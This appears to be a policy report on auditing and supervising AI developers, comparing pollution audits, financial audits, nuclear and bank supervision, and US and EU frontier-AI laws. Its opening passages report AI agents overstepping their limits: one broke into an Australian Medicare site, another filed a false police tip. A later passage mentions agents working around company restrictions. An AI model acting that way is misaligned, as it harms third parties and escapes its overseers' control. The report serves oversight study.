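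Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of stored agent runs, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company had begun the review because of the Hugging Face break-in, so without that attack it might have found the Medicare break-in much later or not at all.

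OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it had needed the four weeks after the discovery for "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first. When the agency tested its portal on 15 September, others could still exploit the weakness.

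Neither method would probably have caught this as it happened. The break-in took about an hour, in one run among billions, and the task was an ordinary research question that gave a supervisor no special reason to watch. An auditor with a sample of 300 runs would almost certainly have missed it. Supervision could have shortened the delay that followed, because a supervisor who read OpenAI's incident records in August could have asked whether anyone had told the Australians. A yearly auditor could have compared the two dates and criticised the delay, but only months afterwards. The harm appears to have been small. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

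On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, falsely indicating that it might have information about a killing.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October, according to a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police had not known. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they searched the site's records and found that a filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended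 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That is a fair account of what happened, but the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and a correction 81 days later would have been of little use.

A live supervisor would probably have missed the tip, because a routine web-browsing test is an unlikely place to look for danger. An auditor had a somewhat better chance of preventing it. Anyone who read the test plan could have asked whether anything would stop the model from submitting a form on a real website. The answer would have been the same on any day of the test, so for this kind of mistake, whether anyone reads the plan matters more than how often someone checks.

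## Whether auditors and inspectors stay independent: evidence from other industries

An auditor or inspector who reads a test plan or a log must also be willing to say what is wrong with it, and someone must then make the company act. Both steps have failed in other industries. Auditors have told paying clients what they wanted to hear, and inspectors have let problems they noticed continue because they misjudged them or because their agency was slow to use its powers. Some of the best evidence on both auditors and inspectors comes from two experiments on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

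### Auditors who no longer depend on the client

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections had failed to control pollution. It ordered the factories likely to pollute most to hire private firms for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Under the court's safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor.

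Hardly anyone trusted the results. Auditors and factories told researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the auditors' incentives. It covered all 473 factories, mostly textile plants, that qualified for pollution audits around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The fee, about $900, covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple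 of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid the most accurate half of the auditors 50 per cent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

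The new rules reduced these false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at factories that had not hired them, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

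About six months after the last audit visit, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

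Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 50 per cent over the limit. The way the researchers chose, paid and checked the private auditors made them more honest, but the factories cut their pollution because a public body might punish them.

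The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated them. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped on its own. Two years may also be too short for auditors and colleges to begin colluding. Because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would agree to pay for one.

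### A "superior" rating at Jensen Farms

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". The same audit firm had rated the farm "superior" a year earlier. Later that summer, melons from the farm caused an outbreak of listeria bacteria that infected 146 people in 28 American states and killed at least 30, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*.

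Staff of a US House of Representatives committee found that the auditor had graded the cantaloupe farm only on basic industry standards and ignored the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) produce safety guidance (CIDRAP News, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). The FDA had concluded that the farm could have avoided the Listeria outbreak by following existing guidance, which included cooling the melons before putting them into cold storage.

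Food Safety News' *Congress gets report on Listeria investigation* says the farm's owners told the committee that they had changed their processing equipment on the advice of one of their auditors. The FDA later named a second-hand machine they had bought as a probable factor in the outbreak. An auditor who has recommended a machine will find it awkward to criticise it a year later. Yet Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) quotes a representative of an audit company that had graded the farm as saying that such audits were not meant to help clients improve their safety standards. Shops often relied on these audits to decide whether food was safe to sell.

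This is much weaker evidence about independence than the Gujarat experiment because it is a single case, the witnesses were not under oath, and nobody showed that the auditor raised the score to keep the client. An auditor with no financial interest in the farm might have used the same checklist and also given it 96. Carvajal (2012) reports in *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* that members of the committee asked the FDA for new rules on third-party audits and complained about the narrow checklist, among other things. An unbiased auditor of AI developers could make the same mistake by giving high marks to a developer whose safety framework leaves out the danger that matters.

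### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The auditing of company accounts is the main example of private auditing under public oversight. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the United States, inspects the largest audit firms every year. It reviews some of their audits and counts how many had serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts were correct.

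*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest inspection figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Audit firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
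| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates show that experienced auditors with detailed standards often sign off without enough evidence, even when they know an inspector may read their files. They don't measure how common bad audits are in general, because the board mostly picks audits it considers risky. Results are worse in some other parts of the market. The board found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

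For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical because earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and it puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the new board may have removed some of its inspectors' proposed findings.

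The post describes this as speculation, and some evidence counts against it. The rate for the four firms was only 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so a low figure isn't unprecedented. Better audits and a more lenient board could both have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did because the law keeps the draft findings secret. Brundage and colleagues want credible oversight of private AI auditors, but whoever provides it could also lose its independence.

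Former PCAOB staff hired by KPMG also gave the firm confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. They brought the lists with them or obtained them from a former colleague. KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

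### More inspections in Gujarat, but little less pollution

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers also tested government inspections in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and choosing at random which factories in that group would get the extra visits.

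The inspectors found many more violations. In a 2014 draft of the paper, the researchers reported that factories in this group were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, a formal notice of a violation, but no more likely to face a costly penalty. Average pollution did not fall significantly, although some factories just above the legal limit moved to just below it.

The factories already had filters and other controls that worked well when switched on, so lack of equipment was not the reason. The regulator also knew about many of the worst polluters. It inspected half of all factories less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. The extra random visits mostly found modest violations, which the regulator rarely punished. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, an average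 factory would have escaped a penalty even if an inspector had come every day.

The researchers then modelled how the regulator chooses where to inspect. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. One way to stop officials from favouring a company is to take away their choice of whom to inspect, but this result suggests that doing so can make inspections less effective. The threefold figure comes from the simulations and not directly from the experiment.

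The regulator's own information was still poor, because it judged a factory's pollution for the whole year from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. The researchers suggest meters that send readings to the regulator automatically, but point out that the legal limits assume measurements taken in person, so the regulator might be unable to punish a factory based on meter readings. They also favour milder, more certain penalties.

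The two experiments tested different things, so they do not show that audits work better than inspections. The audit experiment made reports more truthful, while the inspection experiment added visits without changing their consequences. The inspection experiment also does not suggest that companies had won over the inspectors. In the year before the experiments, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the factories in the audit study at least once.

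### Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant quickly.

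The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had resident inspectors at the plant throughout the years when the hole was growing. Rust and dried acid kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor, and staff had to replace the filters far more often than usual. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that the inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised how important they were or fully passed the information on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

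The agency's headquarters made a separate mistake. In August 2001, after inspections at other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the agency asked similar plants to check for them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it next shut the reactor down to refuel. Agency staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff had made this decision largely to spare the company money. The agency's chairman disputed this.

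The company had also misled the regulator. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements about the state of the reactor lid.

The resident inspectors mostly failed to understand what they saw, much as OpenAI's engineers did when they noticed their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026. Trust in the company may have made this worse, since people ask fewer questions of a company with a good reputation. Little here suggests that the inspectors kept quiet to protect their neighbours at the plant. The delay comes closer to capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests of those it oversees. But it happened at headquarters, among officials who did not work at the plant, so moving inspectors to a different site every few years would not have prevented it.

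### Open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

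Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found many of its weaknesses before it failed. The bank had 31 open findings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, published in April 2023. In late 2021, supervisors criticised the bank's plans for coping with a shortage of cash. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed problems with how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They also meant to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they finished. In the summer of 2022, they began to draft an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management problems, but seven months later they had still not delivered it.

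Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not pressed it hard enough to fix the problems they did find. Staff interviewed for the review said a policy change in earlier years had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision during those years, rejected that explanation. If the staff were right, supervisors became less firm more because of instructions from above than because of friendships at the bank.

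The bank's chief executive was also a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised the bank. Directors have no role in supervision, and the failure has simpler explanations, but the arrangement did not help public confidence.

The private auditor, KPMG, did no better than the supervisors. It approved the bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed, and its opinion gave customers no warning. The accounts may well have followed the rules, which allowed the bank to value many of its bonds at what it had paid for them. Customers also had no access to the supervisors' findings, which were confidential.

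### Matching remedies to causes

These failures have different causes and need different remedies, though people often call them all "capture". Some of the remedies below come from Wills's list of protections for supervisors and from the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor wants to be hired again, and the client can choose a lenient one | Gujarat's audits | An outside body appoints and pays the auditor; standard contract terms; repeat checks | Few qualified AI auditors |
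| The auditor judges its own advice | Jensen Farms | Separate advice from audit; disclose financial ties | The same few experts do both |
| Staff move between overseer and company | KPMG and the PCAOB | A waiting period before changing sides | Fewer people will take the job |
| Overseers come to think like the company | Possibly Davis-Besse | Rotation; work away from the company's offices; outside reviewers; a devil's advocate; staff with varied views | Loss of detailed knowledge |
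| Nobody acts on findings | Silicon Valley Bank; Gujarat's inspections | Deadlines, with automatic limits if the company misses them | Needs legal power |
| Political leaders weaken the overseer | Possibly the PCAOB and Silicon Valley Bank | Several overseers; published findings; comparisons across companies | All of them may miss the same problem |

Repeat business can give an auditor a financial reason to be lenient. As a rough example, suppose an audit firm expects $200,000 a year in profit from a developer for the next five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. An honest critical report would then cost the firm $300,000 on average. If another team repeats one audit in five and always recognises a lenient one, the penalty for leniency must exceed $1.5 million to make the honest report more profitable. If an outside body appoints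 the auditor for a fixed term, however, the developer can't dismiss it for a critical report, which removes most of the incentive to be lenient.

These figures are invented, but there is evidence from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Concern for reputation can counter this pressure, because a report from an auditor known to be lenient is worth less. Reputation should be a stronger check in a market with a few well-known auditors, although Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without public oversight.

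Rotating auditors, a popular remedy, didn't stop the false reports in Gujarat. The court's rules already required factories to change auditors after three years, but each new auditor also wanted to please the factory. Rotation makes more sense for supervisors, whom the company doesn't pay, because it brings in people who haven't grown used to the company's habits. Wills suggests moving supervisors at least every five years, though a new one might need much of that time to learn how a company as complicated as an AI developer works.

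A waiting period before supervisors can join a company they have supervised gives them less reason to please a future employer. Wills suggests several years, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so that people who have just left a developer can't audit it either. In AI, an engineer's knowledge of frontier models may be out of date after two years away, and many of the best candidates would refuse a public job on those terms. If the government paid people during the waiting period, the rule would be fairer and recruitment easier. A narrower rule could bar former supervisors only from working on audits or inspections at their new employer, which would have covered what happened at KPMG.

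Wills also proposes splitting responsibility among several agencies, so that a company would have to win over all of them. Silicon Valley Bank had two supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the state of California, and neither forced it to fix its problems in time. A second overseer adds little protection if it relies on the same reports or waits for the first to act. Wills's suggestion to examine the same issue at several companies together is more promising for AI, because it will show whether one developer's supervisor accepts a week of testing when the others insist on three.

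Most of Wills's remedies are meant to keep a supervisor's judgement independent. They would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had already recorded many of the problems. Those supervisors needed a point after which the bank would face limits automatically, without more evidence. Barr's review suggested requiring badly managed banks to hold extra capital or cash, or limiting dividends and executives' bonuses until the banks improved. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a limit on how many internal agents it could run until it repaired its monitoring. Automatic limits would sometimes punish a company that had a good reason for not fixing a problem sooner, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

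### Who should pay an AI auditor?

If developers pay their own auditors, an audit market can start at once, and the companies that create the risk bear the cost. But each developer can then choose its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and with compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure is the weakest of these measures. It was common knowledge in Gujarat that factories paid their auditors, and this did not make the reports more accurate.

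The closest equivalent to the Gujarat experiment would be a common fund. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and a public body would choose the auditors and set their fees. The fees have to cover thorough work. If developers persuaded the body to keep them low, auditors might skip tests, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped measurements. The body would also need protection from politicians. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, but the SEC still cut its budget.

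Taxpayers could pay instead, which would remove the financial tie to industry, but government cuts could then reduce the auditors' funding. Insurers want to know how risky a developer is because they pay when something goes wrong. But an insurer whose coverage is capped at $500 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Customers and investors also want honest reports, but each would rather someone else paid for them. A common fund looks like the best of these options for compulsory audits, largely because it is the only one that has been tested in something like an experiment.

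### What carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the company couldn't choose or dismiss them, and this part of the result probably applies to AI. The pressure to please clients could be stronger in AI because there are so few of them. An audit firm with a hundred clients can lose one without much harm, but if only five developers need audits, an auditor that offends one loses a fifth of its market. Developers also have few auditors to choose from, which gives a respected auditor some power to resist. METR criticised part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and received wider access five months later.

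An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. METR's work, for example, would lose much of its value if it could no longer see inside AI companies, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't change this. They would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

Random assignment would be harder to copy because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A public body that excluded evaluators with a conflict of interest might have one or two left. But taking the choice of auditor away from the company matters more to the experiment's logic than the lottery does, and an official could do that by appointing an auditor directly. Appointments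 could also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complicated industries, where each new auditor has to spend time and money learning about the client. A single three-year term, with no renewal, would give an auditor time to learn without making it compete for the next contract.

Repeat checks should work well for some AI commitments. A second team can rerun a test on a stored model, or confirm from the logs that the developer ran the test on the date it gave, so auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy. It would be much harder to reward an auditor for correctly judging that a safety framework is good enough. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about an acceptable level of risk without either being biased. An accuracy bonus for such judgements might reward auditors for agreeing with each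 other.

Share ownership is a bigger problem in AI than in these experiments. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Suppose an auditor holds $2 million of shares in a company, and a critical report would reduce their value by 5 per cent. The auditor would lose $100,000, which may be more than the fee for the work. An auditor with shares in a rival would be tempted to be too harsh. A waiting period doesn't solve this, because people can keep their shares throughout it. The simplest rule is to make auditors and supervisors sell before they start. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and excluding everyone who can't sell might exclude much of the available expertise. People who can't sell could still assess other developers, provided their shares weren't in a rival, or explain technical matters to the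 team without a vote on its conclusions.

The inspection experiment applies less directly to AI, because Gujarat's regulator had to choose which of about 20,000 factories to visit, and a supervisor of five developers could visit them all. The supervisor would have to choose which training run, team or set of logs to examine, though, and good information about where trouble is likely should again be worth more than extra visits. Random checks would still be useful at first, when an AI supervisor knows much less about its companies than Gujarat's regulator knew about its factories.

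How Gujarat's regulator used its penalties may be the more useful warning. The strongest were so severe that it kept them for the worst cases, and most factories above the limit could safely ignore it. A supervisor whose only real penalty is to stop the launch of a model worth billions would probably hesitate too. Smaller penalties that it could impose often, such as a fine for each week a repair is late, would make it more credible.

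## What current law lets auditors and regulators see and enforce

No official in the United States can yet fine an AI developer for each week a safety repair is late. The closest equivalent is an Illinois penalty of $1,000 a day, which from January 2027 will apply to large developers that fail to file a form listing their addresses, owners and contacts.

Most of the access that outsiders now have to AI companies is voluntary. No AI law gives anyone the broad daily access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026, but a company can withdraw voluntary access. Several laws now require every large developer to disclose some information. These laws differ mainly in who sees the evidence and what that person can do about it.

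### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore train an extremely capable model without needing an audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

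From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. Under the Act, the company decides most of the content. It can also weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

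Audits start on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Every year the developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework rules. The Act doesn't require an adequacy review.

Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. An auditor can therefore compare a company's public statements with its internal records. But the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. The auditor can check that a developer has the incident procedures it promised, but isn't required to check whether it reported a particular incident on time.

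The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with experts on frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring such experts. The Act doesn't require any public body to accredit auditors, so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the findings. But, as in Gujarat under the old rules, a developer can replace a strict auditor the next year. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can stay or require people who have just left the developer to wait before auditing it. The auditor must, however, list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

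The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews, tests of the models or unannounced visits. An auditor could reasonably argue that assessing a company's internal controls requires talking to the people who run them, and a careful auditor would write interviews into the contract. If the developer still refused, the auditor could say so in the report, which has to describe the methods and information used.

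Employees may hesitate to talk to auditors. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the state, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, but it does not list auditors. An engineer who knows about a skipped safety test would therefore have clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the auditor.

### From the auditor's report to a penalty

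Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for hacking ability before staff use it widely inside the company. In 2028 an auditor samples the records and finds two models that hundreds of employees used for weeks before anyone tested them. The auditor has to decide whether these lapses are "material deviations" and whether the company still "substantially complied", phrases the Act doesn't define. After that, the auditor can only explain the lapses, recommend improvements, assess whether senior staff have the power to do their jobs, and sign the report.

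The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can.

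DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, since the Act exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report during a lawsuit, but officials will usually have to decide whether to sue after reading only the developer's redacted version. The best check on the redactions may be the following year's auditor, who can read the previous report in full and judge whether the developer needed to redact so much.

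Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under Section 25, and can sue or decline to sue whatever the auditor concludes. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a court treated the two untested models in the example as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. That is 0.8 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, and 0.02 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

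The Act doesn't let the attorney general order the developer to test the two models, or to stop using them in the meantime. Publicity may well matter more than the fine, because customers and investors would notice a signed finding that a company had broken its own safety promises. The law firm Cooley (2026) also warns developers that an audit report could serve as a roadmap for regulators and as evidence in lawsuits. These risks give companies a reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives, but also to write vaguer frameworks.

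### What Illinois hears between audits

The Act also creates something closer to continuous supervision. Every three months, a large developer must send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. These summaries are probably the most valuable information the state will receive because, as Bennett argues, the worst dangers may appear before a model is released.

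The agency has little power to follow up on the summaries it receives. The developer can propose a different reasonable schedule for sending them, and the Act doesn't say that officials may demand the full assessment, question the people who wrote it or test the model. But the duty to send these summaries is part of Section 10, so the yearly auditor can compare them with the full assessments. An official who finds a summary suspiciously brief might have to wait months for that comparison, and would then receive it with redactions.

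Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

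The remaining category does not require injuries. It covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might have qualified, because its agents had worked around the company's restrictions for weeks, but whether they had used deception is arguable. The break-in at the Australian Medicare site and the false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly would not have. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the Act without telling Illinois about most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

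### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as following the same core template. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, all three laws also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

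| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes, and covered staff can sue over retaliation | No | Yes |

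An earlier version of New York's bill also required yearly audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. Officials in New York and California therefore have to rely on what developers publish and report, and on anyone who comes forward. If a developer in California skips a test it promised in its framework, then publishes a vague report that doesn't mention the test, it has broken the law, but the attorney general may have no reason to suspect a violation.

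Illinois's audits could also help California and New York enforce their laws. The redacted reports will be public, and an auditor who finds that a developer broke its framework will often have found a violation of those laws too. The attorneys general of all three states could then act on one audit. If the Illinois law stays in force, this would make it more important than its penalties alone suggest.

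Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may leave the law more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two state laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer may be able to follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Congress has discussed bills that would set such a standard but has not passed one.

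### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish companies until 2 August 2026.

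The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how companies must give technical access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how companies can respond before the Commission fines them. After an evaluation, the AI Office can require the company to make changes. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

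The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even just for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. A company with €20 billion of turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office also receives some information without asking. Companies use a secure platform to send it their safety frameworks, reports on individual models and reports of serious incidents, according to the European Commission. Whistleblowers can also report through a confidential channel.

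A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and can face the same questions and fines. The best practical argument for compulsion is that it covers companies that refuse voluntary commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives deeper access than an information request could, but companies can decline to sign such an agreement.

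### How the Commission has used its powers

According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data, but the Commission also asked some of the most advanced developers about safety.

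According to Nemko Digital, the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These questions are useful because an evaluator's contract might stop it from telling the public that a developer ignored its advice, but the developer would risk a fine if it misled the Commission about this.

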